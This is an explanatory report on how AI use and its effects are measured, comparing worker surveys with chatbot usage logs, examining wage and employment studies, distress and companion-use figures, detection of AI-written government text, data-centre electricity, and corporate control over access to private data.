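The August 2026 version of the St. Louis Fed working paper by Bick and colleagues contains the most detailed comparison of survey answers with usage logs. O*NET lists 2,040 detailed work activities, too many for a questionnaire, so each respondent gave a job title and saw only the ten activities that O*NET rates as most important for that occupation. Respondents ticked the activities they did, then those for which they regularly used generative AI. Nearly 14,000 workers took part over four rounds.

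The answers give an adoption rate for each task, meaning the share of people doing the task who use AI for it. The rate was 61% for reading documents to gather technical information and zero for driving trucks. Bick and colleagues call adoption "widespread but shallow" because in more than 80% of occupations at least a fifth of workers use AI, but no task has an adoption rate above 70%.

They then sorted the survey answers and the logs from Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot into the same 332 groups of tasks. If the sources agreed, a group that made up a large share of AI use in one would do so in the others. The correlation between the survey and the logs was only 0.34 for Claude, 0.11 for ChatGPT and 0.10 for Copilot. The logs also correlated poorly with one another, at between 0.08 and 0.38.

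The table shows the largest task in each source. The last column gives the share of US workers whose occupation includes the task, according to O*NET.

| Task | Survey | ChatGPT | Claude | Copilot | Workers with this task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit written materials | 0.1% | 15.1% | 3.7% | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| Design computer systems | 2.0% | 0.5% | 16.7% | 0.1% | 11.5% |
| Gather information | 0.5% | 3.5% | 0.7% | 23.2% | 6.6% |
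| Direct an organisation's operations | 4.1% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 43.0% |

Far more than 2.4% of workers edit documents, but O*NET usually treats editing as part of a larger task, such as drafting legal documents or writing up research. If a lawyer asks ChatGPT to tidy a paragraph of a contract, the classifier has the paragraph but not the lawyer's job, so "edit written materials" looks like the best match. Bick and colleagues conclude that the classifier assigns chats from many occupations to a few generic tasks. The ten largest tasks account for 46–61% of use in the logs and 22% in the survey.

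The survey is not necessarily more accurate than the logs, because the lawyer could not have ticked editing if it was not among the ten activities on the screen. "Editing" is a good label for studying what people ask AI to do. It causes errors when researchers use the logs to work out which occupations use AI, because the lawyer's chat then counts towards occupations that have editing on their O*NET list. Bick and colleagues suggest sorting chats by basic activities instead.

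Some of the disagreement may also reflect timing. The Claude data come from a March 2025 release, and Yin and Ogut date the Copilot conversations to September 2024, whereas the survey ran from August 2025 to May 2026. The survey also recorded whether people use AI for a task but not how much, so a task someone does with AI all day counts the same as one they do with it occasionally.

Even a perfect classifier would not make chat shares equal to adoption rates. Bick and colleagues break down the number of chats about a task as follows:

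chats = task's share of all work × adoption rate × chats needed each time

Suppose that two tasks each make up 10% of work. Half of the people who do the first use AI for it and need one chat each time. Only a quarter use AI for the second, but they need four chats:

First task: 10% × 50% × 1 = 5%

Second task: 10% × 25% × 4 = 10%

The second task has half the adoption rate but generates twice as many chats. Chat shares also leave out people who don't use AI, so on their own they can't show how much AI raises a country's productivity.

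### How the choice of data changes estimates of jobs and pay

Researchers often use chat shares to score each occupation, then check whether jobs or pay have fallen in occupations with high scores. Bick and colleagues name four studies that use such scores, including the payroll study *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, and say the scores are probably inaccurate. They did not recalculate those studies' results with their own data.

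Yin and Ogut tested how much the choice of log matters by running the same regression on Census Bureau survey records from 2015 to 2024 and changing only the usage data behind the occupations' exposure scores. Across ten versions, the largest estimated effect on employment was 1.9 times the smallest. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure was associated with a fall in employment of 0.12 percentage points using the earliest Claude data and 0.22 points using the latest.

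Replacing Claude's consumer chats with requests from business software changed the estimate from negative to positive. The positive estimates were not statistically significant, so the evidence of a contradiction is weaker than the opposite signs suggest.

Yin and Ogut also adjusted the scores to weight each occupation by its share of US employment instead of its share of chats. This shrank the estimated effect by 93% with the Claude-based score and by 42% with the Copilot-based one. However, the adjusted Claude score tends to be higher for larger occupations. Customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers moved to the top, probably in part because these occupations employ so many people. The adjusted estimate is therefore not necessarily closer to the truth, and Yin and Ogut treat the adjusted and unadjusted estimates as the ends of a range.

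The choice could affect public spending. In their hypothetical example, a government uses platform data to decide which occupations receive money from a $10 billion retraining fund. About $3.9 billion would go to occupations that do not count as exposed in the adjusted ranking.

#### Apollo's wage study

*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a July 2026 study from the investment firm Apollo Global Management, measures AI use with Claude usage data alone. It counts an occupation as highly exposed if Anthropic has observed people using Claude for at least half of the occupation's tasks, weighted by importance. The study compares wages in these occupations with wages in other occupations, before and after the start of 2023.

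Edlich and Slok report that real wage growth was 6.7% lower in highly exposed occupations, costing 5.8 million workers $28 billion a year. They detected no effect on employment. Axios's *AI's real threat to jobs could be lower pay* (2026) covered these findings for a wider audience.

Only 11 of the 321 occupations in the study count as highly exposed, and the result depends heavily on the cut-off. Lowering the cut-off from a score of 0.5 to 0.4 reduces the effect to 1.9%. Raising it to 0.6 reduces the effect to 1.7%, which is not statistically significant. Edlich and Slok write that their main estimate "sits between these estimates", but it is more than three times as large as either. Raising the cut-off to 0.6 removes only four of the 11 occupations, so such a large change is a reason for caution about the main estimate.

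One possible explanation is that the main calculation used the score itself rather than the cut-off. The study reports an estimate for blue-collar workers, which could not have come from comparing occupations above and below the cut-off, because none of the 11 highly exposed occupations is blue-collar. If the main result also came from the score, 6.7% would be the predicted difference between an occupation with a score of 0 and one with a score of 1. No occupation scores above 0.75, so the effect on the 11 occupations would be smaller than 6.7%.

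The wage changes listed in the study's appendix also fit poorly with a broad fall in pay. Among the five occupations with the highest scores, real wages fell only for computer programmers. They rose by 2.1–3.2% in the other four, which include customer service and data entry. The average gain across all 321 occupations from 2022 to 2024 was 0.4%.

Nearly half of the 5.8 million workers are customer service representatives. In the survey by Bick and colleagues, 30% of these representatives said they used AI at work, compared with 27% of data entry keyers and 81% of computer programmers. Apollo's study puts all three in the same group and describes the data as "observed adoption". A chatbot could still affect the pay of a customer service representative who never uses AI, but then the study is measuring something other than worker adoption.

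The 95% confidence interval for employment runs from a fall of about 21% to a rise of about 11%, which is too wide to support Edlich and Slok's suggestion that firms are holding down wages instead of cutting jobs. They acknowledge that the aftermath of the pandemic may have affected their results and that they have data from only one AI company. At most, they have shown that pay may have lagged in a few occupations where people often use Claude, not that AI was the cause.

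### Where the evidence agrees

The business and worker surveys rank industries in almost the same order, even though their percentages differ widely. The table uses the late-2025 figures in Allen's note.

| Industry | Firms using AI (BTOS) | Workers using generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 37% | 70% |
| Professional services | 33% | 62% |
| Finance | 30% | 63% |
| Real estate | 24% | 58% |
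| Wholesale trade | 13% | 48% |
| Accommodation and food | 8% | 21% |

Only finance and professional services swap places, and they are one point apart in the worker survey. Worker and business surveys also agree closely in Europe. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) compared workers' answers in a 2024 survey with the share of businesses that reported using AI, across 303 combinations of industry and country. The correlation was 0.86. A policymaker deciding which industries to look at first could use either kind of survey.

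The sources also agree more when researchers group work into broad categories. With nine categories instead of 332, the correlation between the ChatGPT and Claude logs rises from 0.38 to 0.94, and that between the worker survey and ChatGPT rises from 0.11 to 0.58. Even with nine categories, the correlation between the survey and Copilot is only 0.20. Writing was the most common use in earlier rounds of the worker survey, in line with the ChatGPT logs, and is among the leading uses in the Census Bureau's business survey.

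Students' answers are consistent with usage logs too. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) surveyed students at a US liberal arts college and found that the most common use of AI was explaining concepts. Claude's logs and a set of ChatGPT logs from students elsewhere showed similar patterns. This makes it less likely that the surveyed students were just giving respectable answers, although the ChatGPT logs came from volunteers.

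Employers in both business surveys report little effect on jobs so far. The executives described AI's effect on employment as small, and very few firms in the BTOS reported reductions. Their agreement is more informative because the two groups disagree greatly about how common AI is. But the answers date from January 2026 or earlier, and AI models have improved considerably since.

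## Who supplies data on effects outside the workplace?

Researchers studying AI and jobs can check private data against official counts of jobs and firms. They mostly can't do this for AI's effects on mental health, friendship, public writing or electricity use, because official figures on these subjects rarely separate out AI. For example, death certificates record suicides and health surveys cover suicidal thoughts, but neither routinely records whether the person had discussed suicide with a chatbot.

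How well private suppliers can fill this gap depends largely on whether people outside AI companies can observe the effect. Anyone can run an AI-text detector on a government report or buy a satellite image of a data centre. But if someone discusses suicide with ChatGPT, normally only that person and OpenAI can read the conversation.

### Distress in private conversations

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress in a given week. The table gives the shares from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The last column shows each share multiplied by 800 million, the approximate number of weekly users reported in TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025).

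| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

One person can show several of these signs, so adding up the rows would count some people more than once. For suicide, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

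A weekly figure doesn't show how many people are affected over a year. If 1.2 million people discussed suicidal plans each week, the annual total could be anywhere from 1.2 million, if they were the same people every week, to about 62 million, if they were different people each week.

Rare events are also hard to count accurately. OpenAI acknowledges that its system has to tolerate some false alarms in order to catch enough real cases, but it doesn't publish the rate of either kind of error. Suppose that 500 in every million users really discuss plans for suicide, and that a classifier catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else:

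500 × 90% + 999,500 × 0.1% ≈ 1,450

This classifier would flag 0.145% of users, almost exactly OpenAI's published share, but the true share would be only 0.05%. A different classifier that raised no false alarms but missed half the real cases would flag 0.15% of users when the true share was 0.3%. Among 800 million users, those true shares are 400,000 and 2.4 million people. OpenAI may correct its estimates for such errors, but it doesn't describe a correction.

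To measure the errors, an outsider would need to read a sample of conversations, including ones the system had not flagged, since those contain the cases it missed. OpenAI has good privacy reasons for not sharing conversations, and researchers without a legal right of access can't compel it to. More than 170 clinicians helped OpenAI with this work, but in the reviews OpenAI describes, they mostly assessed the quality of ChatGPT's replies rather than the accuracy of the user counts. When assessing the replies, they agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time.

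OpenAI also reports that its updated GPT-5 model gave acceptable replies in 91% of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm. The other 9% is not an estimate of how many of the 1.2 million people received a bad reply, because OpenAI built the tests around cases its models handled poorly. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, the error rates do not represent average traffic.

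OpenAI expects to keep refining its definitions and methods, so later shares may not be comparable with these, as happened when Anthropic changed its sampling. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* reports that the company was also adjusting the thresholds of another classifier, which blocks harmful content and sometimes underestimated its severity.

None of these figures shows whether ChatGPT makes people more or less likely to consider suicide. Any group of 800 million people will include many with suicidal thoughts. Measuring ChatGPT's effect would require knowing how similar people fared without it.

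### Young people and AI companions

Researchers can use surveys to learn about private conversations without reading them. Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries between May and August 2026, according to Век's *Что влияет на благополучие молодёжи* (2026), a Russian news report on the study. Gault's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026) reports that 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Gault also describes the 33% as people who "had an AI companion", which is a stronger claim, because someone who used AI as a companion may only have chatted with a bot once out of boredom.

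Three other surveys show how much the wording and the sample can affect the results. Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026) covers a survey by Young Life, a Christian youth organisation. Common Sense Media, a US organisation that advises families about media, published *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025). Reuters' *Young Europeans turn to AI chatbots for emotional support, survey shows* reports that the pollster Ipsos BVA surveyed 3,800 young Europeans.

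| Survey | Respondents | What they had done | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2026 | Ages 15–22, 16 countries | Used AI as a companion | 33% |
| Young Life, 2026 | Adolescents and young adults, 11 countries | Had an AI companion | More than a third |
| Common Sense Media, 2025 | Ages 13–17, United States | Used AI companions | Nearly three-quarters |
| Ipsos BVA, 2026 | Ages 11–25, four European countries | Discussed intimate or personal matters with a chatbot | Nearly half |

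The difference between Common Sense's figure and Gallup's more likely comes from age and the definition of a companion than from the mix of countries. Gallup found that young people in the United States, Canada and Britain were the least frequent users of AI, yet Common Sense's American survey has the higher figure. The difference is not evidence that AI companions became less popular between 2025 and 2026.

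The European survey is the closest of the four to an official source. France's privacy regulator, the CNIL, commissioned it with an insurer, Groupe VYV.

#### Who is behind the surveys

It is less clear who funded the Gallup study. The full title of its launch page, Gallup's *Boston Children's Hospital*, also names Pinterest, the image-sharing site, which suggests that Pinterest was involved but not necessarily that it paid. The Digital Wellness Lab accepts donations from technology companies, among others, and says it does not do research for hire. Pinterest was the first company to sign the lab's pledge to make the internet healthier for young people.

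Pinterest has a commercial interest in the subject. Its press release *The wellbeing edit* (2026) promotes the site to teenagers as a place for "doing, not scrolling". In the Gallup study, watching short videos was the only online activity associated with lower life satisfaction after adjustment for other factors. That finding is convenient for Pinterest, but it may still be correct.

Common Sense Media (2026) surveyed 1,204 US children aged 9 to 17, of whom 86% used AI, and published the results through its Youth AI Safety Institute. Common Sense Media's *A Comprehensive Report on Teens, Tweens, and AI* (2026) states that AI companionship is unsafe for anyone under 18. According to CHC, a children's mental health organisation, Common Sense Media also supports legislation to ban AI companions for minors. These positions are a reason to check the wording of its survey questions closely. But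 the organisation plans to repeat the survey every year, which would make the survey more useful for monitoring than a one-off study.

#### Does AI make young people lonelier?

People in the Gallup study who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. Common Sense also found that heavier users of AI were lonelier and less happy. Lonely children may turn to AI for support, or relying on AI may displace healthier ways of coping, according to the Common Sense report quoted in Local News Matters' *Kids increasingly turn to AI before adults for help* (2026).

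The first explanation could produce a strong association on its own. Suppose 300 of 1,000 young people are lonely, and half of the lonely ones try an AI companion, compared with a quarter of the others.

| | Used an AI companion | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Lonely | 150 | 150 |
| Not lonely | 175 | 525 |
| Share who are lonely | 46% | 22% |

In this example, about a third of the group has used an AI companion, similar to the share in Gallup's survey. Loneliness is twice as common among the users, even though AI has not made anyone lonelier.

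Other circumstances could affect both loneliness and AI use. Век reports that young people who were financially comfortable, always felt safe at home and got on well with a parent or carer rated their lives 3.4 points higher on a ten-point scale than those in the opposite situation on all three. A teenager who feels unsafe at home might be lonelier and spend more time with a chatbot. Researchers can adjust only for circumstances they asked about.

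Following the same people over time shows which change came first. A study in *Psychological Science* did this for 12 months with more than 2,000 people in English-speaking countries. The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) presents it as proof that chatbots make people lonelier. However, Moen (2026), in *do ai companions make loneliness worse?*, reports that more chatbot use predicted later loneliness and that lonelier people also turned to chatbots more. Moen's article is a weak source because it appears on the website of a company that sells an app, but the two-way result is plausible.

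Experiments are better at identifying causes but usually cover short periods. Moen describes experiments in which a brief session with a companion chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a person. By contrast, *Алгоритм выслушает, но не спасёт* (Antipov, 2026) cites a University of British Columbia study in which talking with other students reduced loneliness by about 9% and talking with a chatbot reduced it by about 2%. Neither result rules out harm from months of heavy use.

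### AI-written text in public documents

Official information about how governments use AI is incomplete. US federal agencies must publish inventories of their AI uses, but the Defense Department and intelligence agencies are exempt, and auditors have found errors and omissions in other agencies' inventories. Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026), in *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, looked for signs of AI writing in documents that governments already publish. This method needs no cooperation from governments or AI companies.

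Their pilot study, presented at a workshop in July 2026, covers 3,068 documents from ten American and Chinese sources. Pangram, a commercial detector, classified each document section by section and calculated the share of text that appeared to be AI-generated. Four of the ten sources showed statistically significant signs of AI writing by 2026. The average flagged share was 7% for the Chinese sources and 5% for the American ones, but the confidence intervals overlap so much that the difference means little.

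| Source | Text flagged, 2026 | 95% interval | Documents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's internet regulator | 13% | 7–19% | 100 |
| China's science ministry | 11% | 2–21% | 42 |
| *Military Review*, a US Army journal | 10% | 4–17% | 35 |
| News from DARPA, a US military research agency | 8% | 0–20% | 13 |

Such estimates can be unreliable when they cover few documents. The DARPA figure covers only 13, so one document flagged from start to finish would produce an average of 8% (1 ÷ 13 = 0.077) even if the others scored zero. The pilot collected documents only until 25 April 2026, so a full year's output would give a more reliable figure.

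The two American sources with the highest scores both come from the Defense Department, which does not have to publish an inventory of its AI uses, so outside detection could add the most there. But *Military Review* mostly publishes essays by serving officers and defence researchers, so a high score could reflect the habits of individual authors rather than an Army decision to adopt AI. The White House science office's releases and AI-related documents in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, showed no signal.

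#### How often is the detector wrong?

Atkinson and O'Bryan checked for false alarms by running the detector on 864 documents from 2021, before ChatGPT. It flagged almost nothing in them, so it does not routinely mistake ordinary bureaucratic prose for AI-generated text. This check is convincing for 2021, but people's writing may have changed since then, partly because they read so much text written by AI.

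The 2021 documents can't show how much AI writing the detector misses. Officials can paraphrase an AI draft until it looks human, and someone who asks AI for ideas but writes the text unaided may leave no trace. The confidence intervals reflect only the variation between documents, so they don't include these errors. Comparisons between the two countries are especially uncertain because there is little independent evidence of how well Pangram works in Chinese. Pangram also helped fund the study, although Atkinson and O'Bryan chose it because independent evaluations had rated it the best commercial detector.

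Another method estimates the AI share of a whole collection without judging individual documents. In a simplified version, suppose a word appears in 1% of human-written sentences and 11% of AI-written ones. If it appears in 2% of the sentences in a collection, the AI share is:

(2 − 1) ÷ (11 − 1) = 10%

Researchers apply the same idea to many words at once. One study that Atkinson and O'Bryan summarise estimated that AI had written or substantially changed 6.5–16.9% of the text in peer reviews for AI conferences soon after ChatGPT's release. Other studies have found growing AI use in scientific papers and in a collection of more than 40,000 news articles. Informal analyses have reported AI use in court opinions and clinical trial registries, but little in US companies' regulatory filings.

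Atkinson and O'Bryan suggest that a monitoring organisation could repeat their test every month on the same sources. They don't think a higher score would justify strong conclusions on its own, but it could show where to look for purchasing records or whom to interview. That seems a sensible use, though accusing a particular official would need much better evidence.

### Electricity for data centres

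Electricity companies meter the power that each data centre uses, but they generally keep individual customers' bills confidential. Public figures rarely show data centres separately. The US Energy Information Administration divides its regular electricity sales figures into residential, commercial, industrial and transport customers, and most data centres fall into the commercial category, along with offices, shops and hospitals.

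Large data centre operators such as Google and Microsoft publish annual electricity totals, but these combine AI with search, email and cloud storage. An AI company that rents its computers may have no electricity bill of its own to report. The European Union requires operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy use to a common database, but it publishes totals rather than figures for each site.

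Even the best-known government-funded figure for data centres' electricity use in the United States is a model-based estimate. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated in 2024 that data centres had used 4.4% of the country's electricity in 2023. Its researchers estimated how much equipment was installed and multiplied this by the power each type draws. They projected a share of 6.7% to 12% for 2028, counting all data centres, not only those running AI.

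Epoch AI, a research group, estimates the power capacity of the largest AI data centres site by site, using satellite images, permits and company announcements. Cooling equipment is a useful clue, because nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat that the site has to remove.

Capacity is still not the same as consumption. A hypothetical 100-megawatt site running at 60% of capacity for a year would use:

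100 MW × 8,760 hours × 60% ≈ 526,000 megawatt-hours

At 90% it would use 788,000 megawatt-hours, 50% more, and the two sites could look identical from above. A satellite image also can't show whether the computers are training a new model, answering users' questions or doing something unrelated to AI.

Even so, outsiders can find mistakes in these estimates. Another analyst can recount the cooling units in the same images, and a permit or utility filing may later show the estimate was wrong. Outsiders have no comparable evidence to check OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of users discuss suicidal plans.

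## Who can get access to private data, and who can take it away?

OpenAI decides whether anyone outside the company can check its figures on distressed users, and it could stop publishing them. For most of the private data described so far, the company that holds the records likewise decides who sees them, in what form and for how long. In 2025 even the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, lost access to private data it had used for years.

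### How the Federal Reserve lost ADP's data

From at least 2018, ADP gave the Fed anonymised data on the jobs and earnings of millions of workers, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in MishTalk's *Flying Blind*. The data covered about 20% of the private workforce and arrived with a delay of roughly a week. Roytburg (2025), in *The Fed just lost a key data feed on the job market*, adds that ADP provided the data for free.

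Fed staff used the data to build their own estimate of employment, which Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chair, described in an October 2019 speech. Official figures initially showed a loss of about 750,000 jobs in the first eight months of 2008, and a later revision doubled that to about 1.5 million. Powell said the staff's measure would have come much closer to the revised figure if it had existed at the time.

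In a speech on 28 August 2025, *Let's Get on with It*, Fed governor Christopher Waller argued for lower interest rates (Waller 2025). He noted in a footnote that preliminary estimates from the ADP data showed "continued deterioration" in the weeks after mid-July. ADP stopped supplying the data soon afterwards. When the Fed met to set interest rates at the end of October, during the government shutdown, it had ADP's public monthly figure but neither its weekly private data nor the official jobs report.

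The evidence for some parts of this story is much stronger than for others.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| ADP shared weekly data with the Fed for years | Powell's 2019 speech and Waller's footnote |
| ADP stopped after Waller's speech | Unnamed sources who spoke to several news organisations |
| Powell asked ADP to resume | Unnamed people who described his letter |
| ADP was unhappy about the publicity | Unnamed sources; ADP has given no reason |

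David Dayen, editor of the political magazine The American Prospect, broke the story. He reported that ADP disliked Waller's disclosure, perhaps because other clients did not know about the arrangement. His sources also said the sharing had begun only in the last few years, which Powell's 2019 speech contradicts. Axios' *The real trouble with the Fed's jobs data turmoil* and Bloomberg Government's *Fed’s Loss of ADP Labor Statistics Adds to Data Vacuum* (2025) both confirmed the suspension. Axios suggested that someone at ADP feared for its relationships with clients, while Bloomberg Government could not establish what had triggered the suspension.

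Powell had talked about the data in public six years earlier, and the minutes of Fed meetings had mentioned them as recently as 2023, so secrecy alone is a poor explanation. Unlike those mentions, Waller's footnote hinted at the state of the August job market before ADP had published its own August estimate, and it appeared in a speech that took sides on interest rates. That might have bothered ADP more than the disclosure itself, but this is a guess. Erica Groshen, the former BLS commissioner, suggested to Roytburg that ADP might have found a fault in its data, that its investors might have asked why it was giving them away, or that it might have wanted to avoid appearing to influence the central bank.

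Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to ADP on 27 October 2025. In the letter, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), she asked whether the reports were true, why ADP had ended the Fed's access, whether the two were in talks, and whether ADP could make the weekly data public. She requested answers by 7 November. ADP does not appear to have replied publicly.

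The next day ADP launched a free weekly series, according to Financial Planning's *ADP rolls out weekly US payrolls after halting data to Fed*. Warren's letter is unlikely to have prompted the launch, because ADP had probably been preparing the series for more than a day. ADP's chief economist, Nela Richardson, declined to tell reporters more about the cutoff, CPA Practice Advisor's *ADP Rolls Out Weekly U.S. Payrolls After Halting Data to Fed* reported.

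The weekly series has lasted. In October 2026 ADP (2026) reported that private employers had added an average of 24,750 jobs a week in the four weeks to 26 September. But it is a weaker product than the one the Fed lost. It appears 17 days after the period it covers, compared with about a week for the Fed's data, and its headline figure is a four-week average of the change in total private employment. If employers added 20,000 jobs a week for three weeks and then cut 60,000 in the fourth, the series would show:

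(20,000 + 20,000 + 20,000 − 60,000) ÷ 4 = 0

A reader would see hiring stop rather than the sudden loss of 60,000 jobs. Fed staff with the underlying data could have looked at the fourth week separately and applied their own weights.

Neither ADP nor the Fed appears to have announced that the Fed got its access back. In March 2026, ADP Research's *Private canaries* (2026) promoted a new paper on how private data could help the Fed, but did not mention the data the Fed had lost. The paper used records from ADP, the investment company Vanguard and the bank JPMorgan Chase, and suggested that such data might have justified an earlier quarter-point interest rate cut in the summer of 2025. This is weak evidence because it comes from one episode analysed with hindsight.

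The case also gives officials a reason not to disclose their sources. The IMF's *Alternative Data and Monetary Policy* (2025) lists the risks that suppliers will stop sharing data or raise their prices, and that outsiders cannot verify decisions based on data they cannot see. An official can reduce the second risk by saying which private data influenced a decision, but the supplier may respond by withdrawing the data.

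### Twitter and CrowdTangle

Social media researchers had gone through something similar with Twitter. From January 2021, the company let approved academics download up to 10 million tweets a month for free. In February 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought it, Twitter announced that it would end free access. A new $100-a-month plan allowed 10,000 tweets, a thousandth of the old academic allowance. Wired reported that the cheapest plan for large users cost $42,000 a month, or about $500,000 a year, which is more than most research grants could cover.

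Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and researchers used to see which public posts were spreading on Facebook and Instagram, in August 2024, less than three months before the US presidential election. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, is better in some respects, since it includes comments. But researchers have to apply for access and commercial newsrooms do not qualify, so fewer people could see the data, and the excluded groups included reporters who had been monitoring Facebook for years.

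### Anthropic's pilot

AI companies have recently become more open, though they set the conditions. In spring 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups design studies of its usage data: Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab, Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic believes no AI company had previously let outsiders do this for studies they could publish.

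Anthropic chose the groups for its pilot without an open competition. Its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) explains that the company picked groups that it already knew, that had expertise it lacked, and that it trusted to cope with the problems of a pilot.

Each study used about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026, and no outside researcher read any of them. The researchers wrote questions, such as whether Claude pushed back on the user, and Claude answered them for every conversation, much as it does for Anthropic's routine index. Software then grouped similar answers to open-ended questions into clusters, and Claude described each cluster. The system dropped any cluster that covered too few people or conversations. The researchers received only the descriptions and counts.

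The Stanford and Oxford groups studied chats on Claude.ai, and METR studied sessions in Claude Code. All three samples came from individual accounts, so they leave out company accounts and requests that other companies' software sends to Claude. That limits what the studies can show about work in large firms.

The contracts let Anthropic review four things: user privacy, information that could help people break its usage rules, its own confidential information, and the accuracy of the research. Otherwise the researchers were free to publish, even if the results were inconvenient for Anthropic. After reviewing their drafts, Anthropic asked for some corrections to descriptions of its method.

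Anthropic had more power at an earlier stage, because its staff checked the results before the researchers saw them and had the final say on what to share. In each study, they edited or removed 1.8% to 3.3% of the open-ended clusters, covering 3.0% to 4.3% of conversations, and briefly told the researchers why each time. Most clusters about misuse stayed in, but Anthropic held back those that described how people had got around Claude's safeguards. This is sensible, since publishing such methods would help others copy them, but it means outsiders cannot use these data to estimate how often the safeguards fail.

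Anthropic has released the exact results that the researchers received, so anyone can check whether their conclusions follow from the clusters.

#### What the three groups found

When Anthropic described the pilot in August 2026, only the Stanford group had finished its write-up. The group found that in over half of the conversations, people delegated consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such work for themselves. In nearly three-quarters of conversations, the person set the direction while Claude assisted, and people usually adapted Claude's answer instead of using it word for word.

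The "over half" figure depends on how broadly Claude interpreted the definition. An email to a client affects someone else and cannot be unsent, so Claude could reasonably count it along with a decision about a lawsuit. The finding is good evidence that people use Claude for more than trivial work, but weaker evidence about how much is at stake.

The Oxford group looked at how people felt while using Claude. In its early results, users tended to be more positive when Claude was warmer, and to push back when Claude refused or disagreed. Neither pattern establishes cause, because friendly users may get friendlier answers and demanding users may ask for more things that Claude refuses.

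METR is trying to measure how much time coding agents save. It compared the time tasks actually took with Claude's estimates of how long they would have taken without AI. The preliminary results suggest that newer models save considerably more time than older ones. METR also compared Claude's estimates with known completion times from an earlier study of developers, and the two were correlated.

That is encouraging, but estimates can correlate perfectly with the truth and still be wrong by a constant factor. Suppose a task would take a developer two hours without AI and takes one hour with it. If Claude always doubles its estimates, it will put the time without AI at four hours:

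True speed-up: 2 ÷ 1 = 2 times

Estimated speed-up: 4 ÷ 1 = 4 times

A constant error like this would cancel out when METR compares one model with another, so the improvement between models is probably more reliable than the size of the saving. That comparison could still be wrong if people gave the newer models different kinds of tasks and Claude overestimated some kinds more than others.

#### Errors that nobody can see

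A badly worded question can produce a plausible but false result. Anthropic gives a hypothetical example in which a researcher uses Claude to identify each user's attitude to running. Claude will give an answer for every conversation, even those that have nothing to do with running. It might classify someone who asks for book recommendations as disliking running because reading is sedentary. The researcher would then see a cluster of users who supposedly dislike running, but couldn't check it against the conversations.

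The same thing can happen with more serious subjects. If researchers ask Claude what went wrong in each conversation and don't let it answer "nothing", every conversation will appear to have a problem. Anthropic also warns that its tool tends to interpret conversations negatively, partly because the tool's instructions slightly favour clusters that clearly describe harmful behaviour. The tool may label ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice", or a correct answer without caveats "overconfidence".

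Anthropic once tested the tool on real conversations and found that about 3% did not clearly fit their cluster. The test covered only conversation topics. Nobody ran the same test for questions about Claude's behaviour or users' emotions, which are central to the Stanford and Oxford studies. Anthropic advises against using clusters to measure how common a harm is, and two runs on the same conversations will sort them differently.

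Anthropic's own researchers deal with bad wording by revising their questions many times over several weeks. The outside groups could not do this because Anthropic would have had to repeat its privacy review for each new set of results. Instead, they tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats. Some questions that worked well there gave misleading results on Claude's data because WildChat contains more casual and creative chats. Anthropic removed all the results from one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected the wording had misled Claude.

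A numerical example shows how a question can pass one test and fail in use. Suppose it wrongly flags 1% of casual chats and 20% of coding chats. If 90% of the test collection is casual and 10% is coding, the overall rate of false alarms is:

90% × 1% + 10% × 20% = 2.9%

If only 40% of the real conversations are casual and 60% are coding, it is:

40% × 1% + 60% × 20% = 12.4%

The question has become four times less reliable without a change to a single word.

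### OpenAI's Economic Research Exchange

OpenAI launched the Economic Research Exchange in June 2026 with a public call for proposals, and named the first participants in August. It lists 14 individuals and teams, mostly university economists, including Anders Humlum of the University of Chicago and Edward Miguel of the University of California, Berkeley.

OpenAI chose the participants, partly by how well their proposals fitted its own research priorities. Its call for proposals (OpenAI, 2026) lists ten broad subjects, including jobs, education, small businesses and market concentration, though OpenAI welcomes proposals on others. It gives priority to people who have already published in the area or who can bring their own unique data, and it may require a technical screening for whoever will do the analysis.

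| | Anthropic's pilot | OpenAI's Exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Three groups that Anthropic already knew | 14 individuals and teams, after an open call |
| Choice of question | The researchers' | The researchers', but OpenAI favours its own priorities |
| Data | Clusters and counts from about 250,000 conversations per group | "Approved" product and usage data under a non-disclosure agreement |
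| Conversations | None | None |
| Money | Anthropic paid for the computing | $25,000, plus $7,500 a month for an assistant |
| Publication | Free after a review on four grounds | Coordinated through OpenAI's review |
| Public copy of the data | Yes | None promised in the call |

If OpenAI pays for the assistant throughout a year-long project, the total is $115,000 (25,000 + 12 × 7,500). This makes the programme realistic for researchers without large grants, but also makes them more dependent on the company than Anthropic's partners were, who received help only with computing costs.

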